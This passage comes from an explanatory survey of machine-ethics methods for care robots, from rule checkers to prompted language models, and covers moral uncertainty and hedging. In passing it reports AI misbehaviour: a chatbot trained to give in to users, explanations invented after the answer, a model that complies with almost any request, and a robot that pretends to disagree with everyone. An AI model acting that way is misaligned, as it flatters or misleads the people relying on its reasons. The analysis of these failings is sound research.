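4. It uses rules of its own to decide whose norms take priority in this situation.

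In the example, combining the norms makes the conflict worse, leaving three incompatible sets of duties. The final level resolves it by putting the law ahead of the user, because the speaker has found a threat. The speaker should therefore report the threat and give up protecting the user's privacy. If it had not found a threat, the user would take priority.

Liao and colleagues don't model the lie to Mr. Smith, but a simple version might have three stakeholders. The care service wants Jonas to do whatever gets Mr. Smith to exercise. Mr. Smith wants to be told the truth about his care. The manufacturer doesn't want its robots to make false statements about themselves. If the adviser has a rule that a patient's wishes take priority in decisions about his own body, Jonas could explain: "I should not lie. The care service wants me to get Mr. Smith exercising, but he wants the truth about his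 care, and his wishes come first."

The stakeholders may hold different ethical theories, which suits a robot that has to represent several. However, the adviser receives only their norms, not the reasoning behind them. Jonas could report that Mr. Smith's wishes prevailed, but could not explain why honesty matters unless a stakeholder had supplied a reason.

### Turning the adviser into a dialogue

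Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, criticize this design because the stakeholders can't control how the adviser uses their norms. They propose a Dialogue Jiminy, in which each stakeholder has an avatar, a program that argues on the stakeholder's behalf. According to the University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, the project developing it runs from 2025 to 2028 with funding from the Luxembourg research funder FNR.

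The avatars would try to persuade each other with a small set of moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, conceding a point and retracting a claim. In the example of the lie, the care service's avatar might claim that Jonas should tell the junkyard story. Mr. Smith's avatar asks why, and the care service's avatar answers that the story will get Mr. Smith to exercise. Mr. Smith's avatar objects that he never agreed to be tricked into better health. If the care service's avatar has no answer, it retracts its claim. Jonas could then say: "I won't lie, because the care service had no answer to the objection that Mr. Smith never agreed to this."

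The system would use language models in two modules. One would turn norms that people write in ordinary language into formal rules, and the other would turn the formal dialogue into an explanation. The dialogue itself would follow a fixed protocol.

Pardo and colleagues present a plan but no test results. They want avatars to choose how they argue, so tests should check whether the best argument wins or just the best strategy. The 2018 article raises a similar concern that a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's could have an unfair advantage.

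### Systems that learned from examples

All the systems so far need someone to write rules. Around 2020, several groups tried to get moral judgments from text instead.

*Alfie* (Turan, Schramowski and colleagues, 2020) uses a Furhat robot, which has a customisable face and voice. A user asks a question that begins "Should I" or "Is it okay to". A language model converts the question into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then calculates a moral score between −1 and 1, based on how similar the question is to other sentences. Alfie says no below −0.1, yes above 0.1, and otherwise gives a neutral answer. It also moves its head to match its answer and shows whichever of eight emotions is closest to the question.

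The method takes some account of context. For example, it rates "killing time" as positive and "killing humans" as negative. But Alfie can only take in a short question such as "Should I lie to a patient?", not the whole story of Mr. Smith. If that question scored −0.3, Alfie would answer "No" and shake its head. It couldn't give a reason for its answer, because the score isn't derived from reasons.

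Alfie occasionally asks whether the user agrees and stores the reply. Turan and colleagues wanted to retrain it on the disagreements, which would let ordinary people correct the robot without knowing any logic. But a correction changes a score rather than a principle, so a user who objects to the answer about lying to patients can't know what else the correction will affect.

Other researchers collected "rules of thumb", short moral statements such as that you shouldn't slap people. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on judgments of this kind, and found that machines have the potential to make ethical judgments, according to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MoralDial*. Sun and colleagues wanted a chatbot that could also discuss its judgments. They first trained two existing chatbots on rules of thumb, and then on about 384,000 constructed examples of four skills:

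| Skill | What the chatbot learns to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Give a moral view | 147,305 |
| Explaining | State a rule of thumb when asked why | 179,397 |
| Revising | Change its answer after the user states a conflicting rule | 43,049 |
| Applying | Follow the same rule in a new question | 14,198 |

If asked about the lie, such a chatbot might say that Jonas should tell the truth and, if asked why, add, "You shouldn't deceive people who depend on you." That is more than Alfie can offer. But the chatbot has learned to answer first and then give a suitable rule, so the rule may not be what produced the answer. Sun and colleagues score explanations by how well the rule agrees with the answer, which rewards consistency but can't detect a reason made up afterwards. The scoring program also classified only 78% of its test cases correctly.

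The training in revision has a drawback too, because the test rewards agreeing with the user, a habit that later language models also have. The chatbot fails if both its first answer and its revised one clearly conflict with the user's rule. If a user insisted that lying is fine whenever it improves someone's health, a chatbot that stuck to honesty would lose points.

### Prompting a language model for several frameworks

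Today's language models need no special training to discuss Mr. Smith. A designer writes a prompt that describes the situation and tells the model how to argue. To get several views, the designer can ask for them all in one answer or ask separately for each, so that the first argument doesn't influence the next. The result could be:

"A utilitarian would say that if the story gets Mr. Smith moving, it could help his heart and add years to his life, and the only harm would be a wrong idea about a junkyard. A Kantian would answer that it's his heart, and he can't make decisions about it while Jonas controls what he believes. Has anyone asked him what he would enjoy doing?"

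No programmer had to foresee that last question, and it may be the most useful part of the answer.

A designer can also set up a multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model defend different frameworks and criticise one another before a person or another copy judges the result. This resembles the Dialogue Jiminy, but without fixed rules for when an argument is defeated. Copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things, so adding more copies won't help much if none of them generates the option of asking Mr. Smith.

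In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models argue within a theory when told to. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion by importance. A criterion for the lying story might be that the answer considers whether Mr. Smith would agree to the plan. A language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

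Such a test would be little use for a robot that has to argue both sides if the criteria favoured one conclusion. To check for this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments had almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the experts wrote criteria based on a single theory, and the models had to reason within it. The models averaged 65.9% on Kant's deontology and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism. They did significantly worse on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and on Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to. Scores varied more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. A designer who wants a robot to reason from virtue ethics should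 therefore test the particular model first, because its answers may be fluent but make little use of the theory.

On the main set of dilemmas, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but 48% of those for weighing considerations against each other, according to the article's table (its text gives somewhat lower averages). The two Claude models often listed considerations and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. A robot that did this would sound balanced about Mr. Smith but would not help the nurse decide.

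These scores are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. It is hard to predict by how much, because the scores did not follow model size or results in mathematics and coding.

The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a later test, Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, which tested 2026 models on 100 everyday dilemmas. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most focused on outcomes and did almost anything users asked. The choice of model therefore gives a robot a moral leaning, whether or not the designer wants one.

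Instructions changed this leaning, most of all in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Brady told models to reason in terms of duties, they gave arguments from consequences much less weight, while the opposite instruction had a weaker effect. A robot meant to present the cases for and against the lie might therefore argue more strongly for honesty. But the benchmark measures how models respond to users' requests, which may not predict how well they argue for a view in a discussion.

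### Combining a language model with a rule checker

A hybrid system could use a checker such as HERA to reach the verdict and a language model to communicate with the user. The nurse describes the situation in her own words, and the language model turns it into a causal agency model. The checker applies the principles and returns the conditions that failed. The language model then explains the result. Pardo and colleagues propose a similar combination of a logic engine and a chatbot for experiments with users, but report no results from it.

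With this approach, nobody has to write a model for every dilemma, and the verdict still comes from a rule that people can read. But the language model may translate the dilemma badly. Under the Pareto principle, for example, moving the −1 from the false belief to the act of lying turns honesty from permissible to impermissible. The language model chooses where the −1 goes when it fills in the utilities, and the checker can't test whether that choice is reasonable. If it isn't, the robot would accurately explain a verdict based on the wrong model.

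The robot should therefore state its assumptions before it gives a verdict, and let the nurse correct them. It might say, "I'm assuming that the story would work, and that misleading Mr. Smith is bad for him but matters less than his health. If that's right, double effect forbids the lie, because the lie works only by misleading him." If the nurse replies that he has already seen through two such stories, the language model has to change the causal links, and the checker runs again.

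The explanation also needs a check, because a language model could add a persuasive point that played no part in the verdict, such as that Mr. Smith's daughter would be upset. A simple safeguard is to store the reason in a template and let the language model rephrase only the rest of the conversation. The reason then sounds stiffer but stays accurate.

### How the methods compare

The following comparison comes from how each system works, not from a test of one against another.

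| Method | Is the stated reason the one that decided? | What it can discuss | Effect of rewording the story | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Yes, within the formal model | Dilemmas that someone has modelled | None, if the model stays the same | Model, principle and sentences |
| Reason extraction | Yes, and it shows what would reverse the verdict | The same dilemmas, but slowly | None, if the model stays the same | Model and formula |
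| Jiminy | Yes, including whose norms took priority | Situations that the norms cover | None, if the facts stay the same | Norms, attacks and priorities |
| Alfie | It gives no reason | Short questions in a set form | May change the score | Scores and stored feedback |
| MoralDial | Not necessarily | Open conversation | May change the answer | Training examples and answers |
| Prompted language model | Not necessarily | Almost anything | May change the answer | Prompt and answers |
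| Hybrid | Yes, if the wording sticks to the checker's result | Whatever the language model can translate | May change the formal model | Formal model, verdict and wording |

Language models are already suitable for helping a nurse reflect, because they can raise useful new points and their arguments don't need to be the basis for any decision. Using them to explain a robot's own conduct is risky, because even a good argument is misleading if it played no part in the robot's choice.

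Many recent models write out their thinking before they answer, but the written thinking doesn't prove how the model reached its answer. Across the 14 models that Chiu and colleagues tested, the quality of the thinking correlated only moderately with the quality of the final answer after they corrected for length (r = 0.47, p = 0.08), and barely without the correction. For models such as GPT-5, outsiders usually see only a summary of the thinking.

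A better test uses Lindner and Möllney's idea of a necessary reason. Suppose a language model's answer is that Jonas may not lie because Mr. Smith hasn't agreed to it. The tester can change only one detail of the story, so that last year Mr. Smith asked Jonas to use any trick that would get him out of his chair. If the new answer still forbids the lie but now cites a duty of honesty, Mr. Smith's lack of agreement probably didn't decide the first answer.

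Testers can check consistency in a similar way by changing the words and keeping the facts. For example, they could leave out the phrase "misuse his trust", or ask whether Jonas should be honest instead of whether he should lie. For a hybrid, they should compare the formal models as well as the verdicts, since two different models can lead to the same verdict by chance. A rule-based system passes this test automatically, but only because a programmer has already translated the story into symbols. Two programmers who heard the story in different words might have written different models.

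Errors are also easier to find in rules than in language models. In Lindner and Möllney's article, the inequality in the definition of "bad" is reversed, so a thing counts as bad if its utility is above zero. A careful reader can spot this because the definition of "good" just above it amounts to the same thing. If a language model had learned the same confusion, an auditor would have no such line to read and could discover the error only from the model's answers.

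## Signalling uncertainty

If a nurse asks Immanuel whether Jonas may lie to Mr. Smith, "I'm not sure" may be an honest answer, but it doesn't help her much. The robot might doubt that Mr. Smith would believe the story, that the deception would be bad for him, or that it is ever right to mislead a patient for his own good, and she could respond to each doubt differently.

### What the robot is unsure of

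| Doubt about | What the robot could say | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I don't know whether he would believe the story." | Ask someone who knows him well |
| The value of a consequence | "I don't know how much he would mind the deception." | Find out what he cares about |
| The right principle | "I don't know whether it's right to mislead someone for his own good." | No observation will settle it, so someone has to weigh the arguments and decide |

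The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reserves the term "moral uncertainty" for doubts about basic moral principles. Lindner and colleagues use it for not knowing how good or bad a consequence is, which is better called value uncertainty.

A robot should voice a doubt only if it could change the answer. Suppose the robot Immanuel doesn't know whether Mr. Smith's false belief has a utility of −4, −1 or 0. This doesn't affect the utilitarian verdict, because the lie scores at least 1 and honesty scores −5. But the verdict under double effect depends on whether the false belief is bad at all. If it is, the lie relies on a bad means, and otherwise it passes all five conditions. So Immanuel can give the utilitarian verdict without hedging, but should hedge when it explains double effect.

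The same applies to doubts about facts. In HERA's model a failed lie carries no penalty, so a utilitarian robot would recommend lying however small the chance of success. Suppose instead that Mr. Smith would lose trust in Jonas if he saw through the story, with a utility of −3. The lie then has a utility of 4 if it works and −8 if it fails, so it beats honesty only if its chance of success is above 25%. A robot that estimates this chance at 30% should mention its uncertainty, because the estimate is close to the threshold, but it has little reason to do so at 90%.

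### Cake or death

Lindner and colleagues use Armstrong's "cake or death" problem to show how a robot can keep track of value uncertainty. The robot can bake a cake or kill three people. It knows what each act would cause, but not whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. Four causal agency models cover the possibilities, and the robot starts with a degree of belief of 0.25 in each.

The robot then sees someone praise a cake and someone else punish a killing. Lindner and colleagues assume that people praise a thing with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is not, and punish it with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 if it is not. After each observation, the robot multiplies its belief in each model by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

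| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a cake | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Utility of three deaths | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Belief at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Belief after the praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Belief after the sanction for killing | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Utilitarian principle permits | baking | baking | killing | killing |
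| Double effect permits | neither | baking | killing | both |
| Pareto principle permits | both | baking | killing | both |

For model 2, for example, the praise gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The four products add up to 0.50, so the new belief is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The sanction then gives 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32, which becomes 0.64 after rescaling.

The robot's belief that an act is permissible is the sum of its beliefs in the models where the principle permits that act. For baking, this gives:

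- Utilitarian: 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80
- Double effect: 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80
- Pareto: 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.96

For killing, the results are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36.

The utilitarian principle and double effect both give 0.80 for baking, but the remaining 0.20 has a different source in each case. The utilitarian robot is unsure because deaths might be good, in which case it ought to kill people instead, while the double-effect robot is unsure because cakes might be bad. A listener would miss this difference if both robots only said "I'm 80% sure".

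The same evidence can also affect belief differently under each principle. After the praise for the cake, belief that baking is permissible rises from 0.50 to 0.80 under double effect but stays at 0.50 under the utilitarian principle, because three deaths outweigh one cake either way. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether utilitarian people also find the praise less informative.

The method cannot distinguish a lack of opinions from disagreement, which matters in conversation. If one person praises a cake and another disapproves of it, the two observations cancel out. The robot then has the same numbers whether it has heard from nobody or from twenty people who were evenly split. It should also keep count of the opinions it has heard, so that it can tell a nurse either "I don't know what people think about this" or "people disagree about this".

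The robot's starting beliefs also need care. This robot starts evenly split on whether deaths are good or bad, and after one sanction it still gives a probability of 0.20 to deaths being good. Each further sanction multiplies the odds against this belief by four, so the probability falls below 0.01 only after four sanctions in all. An even split keeps the example simple, but users would not want a care robot to tell them it is only fairly sure that killing is wrong.

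### Weighting theories by how likely they are

In the cake example the robot applies one principle at a time. When it doubts the principles themselves, it needs some way to combine them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue for choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, and credence is how strongly one believes the theory. For an option A:

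expected choiceworthiness of A = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of A under that theory)

Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian values come from HERA's model, 4 for the lie and −5 for honesty. Let the deontological theory give the lie −10 and honesty 0. Then:

- Lie: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6
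- Honesty: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3

The lie scores higher than honesty. If the deontological theory gives the lie −20 instead, the lie scores −5.6 overall and honesty scores higher, although the robot's credences are the same.

MacAskill and colleagues object to the simpler rule of following whichever theory has the highest credence, because the result then depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so she follows utilitarianism. She then learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different versions, and she has 30% credence in each. The theory that forbids the killing now has the highest credence, so under this rule she has to change her mind, even though both utilitarian versions still permit it. The same problem would arise for a robot with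 several principles in its library whenever a programmer added a variant of one of them.

Following the favourite theory also ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters and must choose between three options. Two of the options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both views. MacAskill and colleagues think the third option is the right choice, even though the person is certain that it is slightly wrong.

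### Do the theories share a scale?

The most serious objection to the calculation is that the −10 has to be in the same units as the utilitarian's 4 and −5, and it isn't clear that such units exist. If a programmer multiplied all the deontological numbers by ten, that theory would still rank every option in the same order, but the weighted sum would be very different. Many theories don't even use numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kantians don't say that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

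There are several replies:

- **Common ground.** Some theories agree about most things, and one can use the agreement to set the scale. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can still give a human life the same value. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends comparisons within classes of theories that share enough principles. This helps little with the lie, where the theories have so little in common.
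- **A universal scale.** On this view, all moral theories rate acts on one scale of choiceworthiness and disagree only about where each act belongs. But rival theories may not really use the same scale.
- **Equal say.** One can rescale the theories so that each has the same influence before weighting them by credence. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options equal for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's values across all possible options, when the theories can't be compared directly.
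- **Voting.** If a theory only ranks options, one can treat its ranking as a ballot and combine the ballots with a voting rule.

Lockhart's method scores each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0, then weights those scores by the credence in each theory. The lie therefore scores 0.6 and honesty 0.4. With only two options, these scores equal the credences in the theories that favour each option.

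The method becomes more useful once Jonas can also remind Mr. Smith of his grandchildren. If the reminder has a chance q of making him healthy and breaks no duty, its utilitarian value is 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5, which rescales to 10q/9, and it scores 1 under deontology. Its total is therefore 0.6 × 10q/9 + 0.4, which is higher than the lie's 0.6 if q is above 0.3. So even a robot that leans towards utilitarianism should recommend the reminder if it has a better than 30% chance of working. But the method is applied to each choice separately, so the relative weight of the same two theories can change from one choice to the next. A series of such choices can then be worse than an alternative by every theory's standards.

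Externalists such as Brian Weatherson reject the whole project because they think that what someone ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on which ones the person believes. Weatherson adds that people should care about things like kindness and honesty rather than about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a conscientious person can care about both.

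A more practical difficulty for a robot is that someone has to enter the credence of 0.6. The number could come from the designer, a survey or the household, but none of these obviously measures how likely utilitarianism is to be true. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) cites an argument by Bogosian that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics will find it hard to work together, and that any single theory is unlikely to be right. This is a good reason for a robot to consider several theories, but it doesn't establish how much credence to give each one.

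*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank the ethical theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them numerical credences. A lower-ranked theory matters only where the higher-ranked ones leave the choice open. The drawback is that a tiny benefit under the top theory can outweigh a terrible wrong under the next one.

In a conversation, the robot can use the calculation to find where its answer changes, so it doesn't have to defend any particular number. With the original numbers, the answer changes when the lie scores −13.5 under the deontological theory, which is 1.5 times the 9-point difference between the options under utilitarianism. The robot could say, "I lean towards the lie, but if you think deceiving a patient is much worse than letting him stay unwell, Jonas should be honest." The nurse can agree or disagree with that without knowing about credences.

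### How a robot sounds and looks unsure

People also signal doubt without explaining it. *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Stellmach and Lindner, 2018) collects cues from earlier research on human speakers and animated talking heads. Unsure speakers use more fillers such as "hm", take longer to answer, raise their intonation and add comments like "I guess" or "perhaps". They also shift their gaze, smile and move their eyebrows more. An animated head can look certain by nodding a little, and uncertain by making many unnecessary sideways movements.

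Stellmach and Lindner made two videos of the robot Immanuel. In both, it describes the footbridge version of the trolley problem and says that it would push the big man to save the five people. The confident Immanuel says so directly, with a few nods and small eye movements. The hesitant one says, "hm, I think, I would probably, hm, push the man off the bridge". It speaks more slowly, pauses longer between phrases, looks at the viewer less, and keeps moving its eyes and turning its head from side to side. Stellmach and Lindner set the direction, duration and strength of each movement by hand, and adjusted them until the result looked natural to them.

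Eighty German-speaking people, recruited through social media, each watched one of the videos. They rated on a five-point scale how much blame the robot would deserve for pushing the man, judged whether pushing him was wrong, and rated their impression of the robot.

| | Confident robot | Hesitant robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blame, all 80 people | 4 | 4 | p = .052 |
| Median blame, 53 people new to trolley problems | 3.5 | 5 | p = .029 |
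| Judged pushing the man wrong, all 80 people | 73% | 77% | p = .69 |
| Average warmth, out of 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | p = .51 |
| Average competence, out of 5 | 2.81 | 2.80 | p = .52 |

Stellmach and Lindner predicted that people would blame the hesitant robot more. They found no significant difference among all 80 participants. The difference became significant when they excluded the 27 who already knew about trolley problems, because they thought these people might have decided without listening carefully.

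This explanation is reasonable, but Stellmach and Lindner came up with it after seeing the main result. Researchers who try several subgroups will sometimes find a difference by luck. The blame tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect only an increase in blame. This fits the prediction, but a two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value for the newcomers, to just under .06. Stellmach and Lindner also didn't test whether newcomers reacted differently from people who knew the problem. The result justifies another study, but it is too weak to show that hesitation makes people blame a robot.

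Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Stellmach and Lindner had expected hesitation to make the robot seem more human, since people in earlier research blamed humanlike robots more for sacrificing someone. But they didn't measure how human it seemed. They also suggest that slow speech made the robot appear to have thought carefully, and people tend to blame someone more for a bad act done deliberately than for one done on impulse. The slow speech, fillers, hedges and head movements all came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A third video, in which Immanuel thinks for several seconds and then answers firmly, would help. Stellmach and Lindner also didn't ask viewers whether the robot seemed unsure, so some may just have thought it was slow.

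The choice of dilemma also matters. Sixty-six of the 80 participants would not have pushed the man. A robot that expresses doubt and then says it would kill him anyway may look worse than one that seems unaware of any problem. Hesitation might have the opposite effect if the robot decided not to push him, and Stellmach and Lindner recommend testing this. They also suggest testing hesitation with the lying story, where people are more open to either answer. Saying that the decision was difficult may work better than a string of "hm"s, since it reduced distrust of human utilitarians in a study that Myers and Everett discuss.

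### Language models rarely hesitate

A programmer had to add Immanuel's doubts to a confident sentence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models express doubt by themselves when a question is hard. The Penn State-led team presented the study at a conference in June 2026. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 had to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in earlier studies.

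One experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People went against the majority choice about 17% of the time. The models, each given the same pairs 60 times, did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that people hesitate, because a group can be divided even if each member is certain.

Dickerson and colleagues therefore added the option to flip a coin. People used it in all kinds of cases, but the models hardly ever did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that chose it most often, did so much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with "I need more information" or with statements that both patients, or neither, deserved the kidney. The models still rarely chose these options, so the wording of the coin option wasn't the main problem.

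A model shouldn't necessarily hesitate as often as people do. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) quotes Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, as suggesting that people may be indecisive because they don't want to "accept agency". If so, some people chose a coin flip to avoid responsibility, not because they believed the patients had equal claims. A doctor wouldn't want a robot to copy that, but a firm recommendation in a case that divides people can hide that there is anything to discuss.

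Later studies found similar results. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments well only where people largely agreed. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT series were much less likely than people to be nearly evenly split. Some small older models were about as undecided as people, but their indecision seemed random rather than a response to ambiguity in the dilemma.

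A hedge from a language model isn't always a sign of doubt. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examines 31 answers that a small model gave to trolley problems. In one, the model wrote that there is no one "right" answer and then rated its confidence as 8. It gave the same rating in an answer that firmly chose to divert the trolley.

### Can training or prompting help?

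Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. None of the models had expressed indecision before, but afterwards they did so fairly often. They also became better at predicting individual decisions, by up to about 20 percentage points. However, more than 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

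Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tried adding randomness instead. They gave 32 open models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and measured the probability p that a model gave to one of two choices. Its uncertainty in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Binary entropy measures the uncertainty in a choice between two options. It is 1 for an even split and about 0.47 when one option has a probability of 0.9. Confidence depended more on the model than on the kind of dilemma. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are unsure whether it is worse to act or to do nothing. Most models were about equally confident on both questions.

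Kwon and colleagues then randomly switched off some of each model's attention weights while it was answering. At the higher of two settings, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences. The researchers describe this as reducing overconfidence, but their own breakdown shows that uncertainty rose mainly because the models' choices varied more from one dilemma to another. The average uncertainty within each dilemma hardly changed. For example, a model that gave the first choice a probability of 0.9 in two dilemmas might now give it 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, which makes its choices more varied but leaves it just as sure of each one. The method may therefore make a model's choices more like people's without making it any more hesitant about Mr. Smith.

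Other kinds of training have mixed effects. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training a model to be helpful made it better at acknowledging uncertainty but worse at other parts of moral reasoning. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model learned to argue from assigned ethical frameworks by judging its own arguments against one another. It became more decisive but more pliable, and its moral judgment did not improve. A robot that argues well for several theories may therefore need separate training to recognise when those theories leave a question open.

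Prompting a model to signal uncertainty is easy to try, but it doesn't always work. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on preference questions that had no determinate answer. The models tended to make unstated assumptions to reach an answer, for example by completing a partial list in alphabetical order. An explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not in others, so models don't always detect that information is missing.

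Asking a model for the parts of an uncertain answer may work better than telling it to be less confident. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), which is about ambiguous social situations, recommends separating what the user reported from what the model inferred, offering several interpretations without ranking them too early, and asking what evidence is missing. A prompt for the lying story could ask the model to list what the nurse has said about Mr. Smith, what the model is assuming, and which assumption would reverse its advice. This is a proposal, and designers should test whether it produces doubts in the right cases.

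### When to hedge, and how

- **Hedge when the doubt could change the answer.** If Jonas should be honest whether or not the story would work, the robot doesn't need to discuss how gullible Mr. Smith is.
- **Name the doubt and ask for what would settle it.** "Would he mind if he found out?" is more useful than "I think, probably not."
- **Use a few clear levels.** *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) proposes low, medium and high uncertainty instead of probabilities, each with its own rule and a plain explanation. For moral advice, a robot could give its answer directly at the low level and add the main assumption at the medium level. At the high level, it could explain the disagreement and leave the decision to the person.
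- **Put the doubt into words.** Fillers and sideways head movements don't tell the listener what is in doubt, and Stellmach and Lindner found no sign that they improve people's impression of a robot. A short pause before a hard answer is probably harmless.
- **Explain any drastic recommendation that survives the doubt.** If the robot is unsure and still favours deceiving a patient, it should say why it wouldn't wait or try something milder first.
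- **Don't invent doubt to seem modest.** The robot should be certain that it may not kill three people instead of baking a cake. It should also be brief in an emergency, when a bystander needs an instruction and can hear about the uncertainty later.
- **Check hedges against easy cases.** A designer can give the robot some dilemmas that divide people and others on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the forbidden film. If it hedges equally often on both, its hedges tell the listener nothing about how hard a question is.

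## Disagreeing with the user and asking for reasons

When someone tells Immanuel that Jonas should lie to Mr. Smith, the robot can agree, object or ask why. In a 2017 study by Lindner and colleagues, participants talked with Immanuel about whether a lie like Jonas's was permissible. The robot first signalled that it was unsure, then disagreed with whatever view the participant held, and finally asked for a justification.

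Some participants tended towards utilitarian judgments and others towards deontological ones. Those who leaned utilitarian were more certain of their view at first, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the dialogue. Both groups included people who defended the lie and people who argued against it. This is possible because either framework can favour either answer, depending on which consequences or duties a person counts.

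Lindner and colleagues concluded from the variety of arguments that social robots need to represent moral reasons in more detail. For example, the model of the lying story represents the false belief as bad, but not whether it is bad because it betrays Mr. Smith's trust or because his health is his own business.

### Which of the three moves mattered?

The gap in certainty could have closed because the utilitarian-leaning participants lost confidence, the others gained it, or both. A designer would want to know which. If confident people became less sure, the robot may have got them to reconsider. If hesitant people became surer, it may have helped them work out their reasons, or it may have made them more resistant to changing their minds.

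All participants went through the same three moves, so the study can't show which of them closed the gap, or whether any did. People who give a very high rating the first time often give a less extreme one the second time, whatever happens in between. To find out, researchers could have Immanuel agree with some participants and disagree with others, and ask only half of each group for reasons. Another group could spend the same amount of time thinking about the story by themselves.

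In Wächter and Lindner's later study, Immanuel asked for an explanation without arguing against anyone. Participants still gave many different arguments about the lie, so a robot doesn't have to disagree with people to get varied reasons from them. The comparison is only partial, because some participants had just learned that Jonas did the opposite of what they wanted, which is a mild kind of disagreement, and because the study measured blame rather than certainty.

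The order of hesitation and disagreement could matter too. A robot that hesitates before disagreeing seems to have thought about the question, while one that hesitates afterwards would seem to be backing down.

When a robot asks "Why do you think so?" after objecting, the question sounds like a demand for a defence, and people may give arguments they don't much care about. Asking first would let the robot respond to the person's actual reason. For example, if a nurse thinks the junkyard story is a harmless white lie, a prepared objection about duties to patients will miss her point. The 2017 order, in which the request for reasons comes last, has the practical advantage that the robot doesn't need to understand the answer, though this matters less for a robot with a language model.

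### Is it honest to oppose everyone?

Suppose the nurse favours the lie, Mr. Smith's daughter opposes it, and each talks to Immanuel alone. The robot tells the nurse that the lie would be wrong and the daughter that it would be right. When the two compare their conversations, each learns that the robot took the other's side, and neither knows what it would recommend.

Every argument Immanuel used could still be sound, since its principles lead to different verdicts on the lie. But "I disagree" is misleading because it implies that the robot has weighed the question and reached a view, when it would have said the opposite to someone with the opposite opinion. This is awkward in a conversation about whether a robot may deceive people for their own good. An experimenter can explain afterwards in a laboratory, but nobody does that in a household.

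The robot could avoid the problem by saying that it is playing devil's advocate: "I'll argue against whichever side you take so you can test your view. My arguments may not reflect what I think." It can then present the best opposing case without pretending to believe it, and the person can ask it to stop. This also preserves the robot's credibility for when someone needs real advice.

One objection is that people may dismiss an argument if they know it is an exercise, and might think harder if they believe someone really disagrees with them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same objections and telling only one group that the robot is playing a role. But if an argument works only because the listener thinks the robot believes it, the robot is relying on a false belief to achieve a good end, just as Jonas would.

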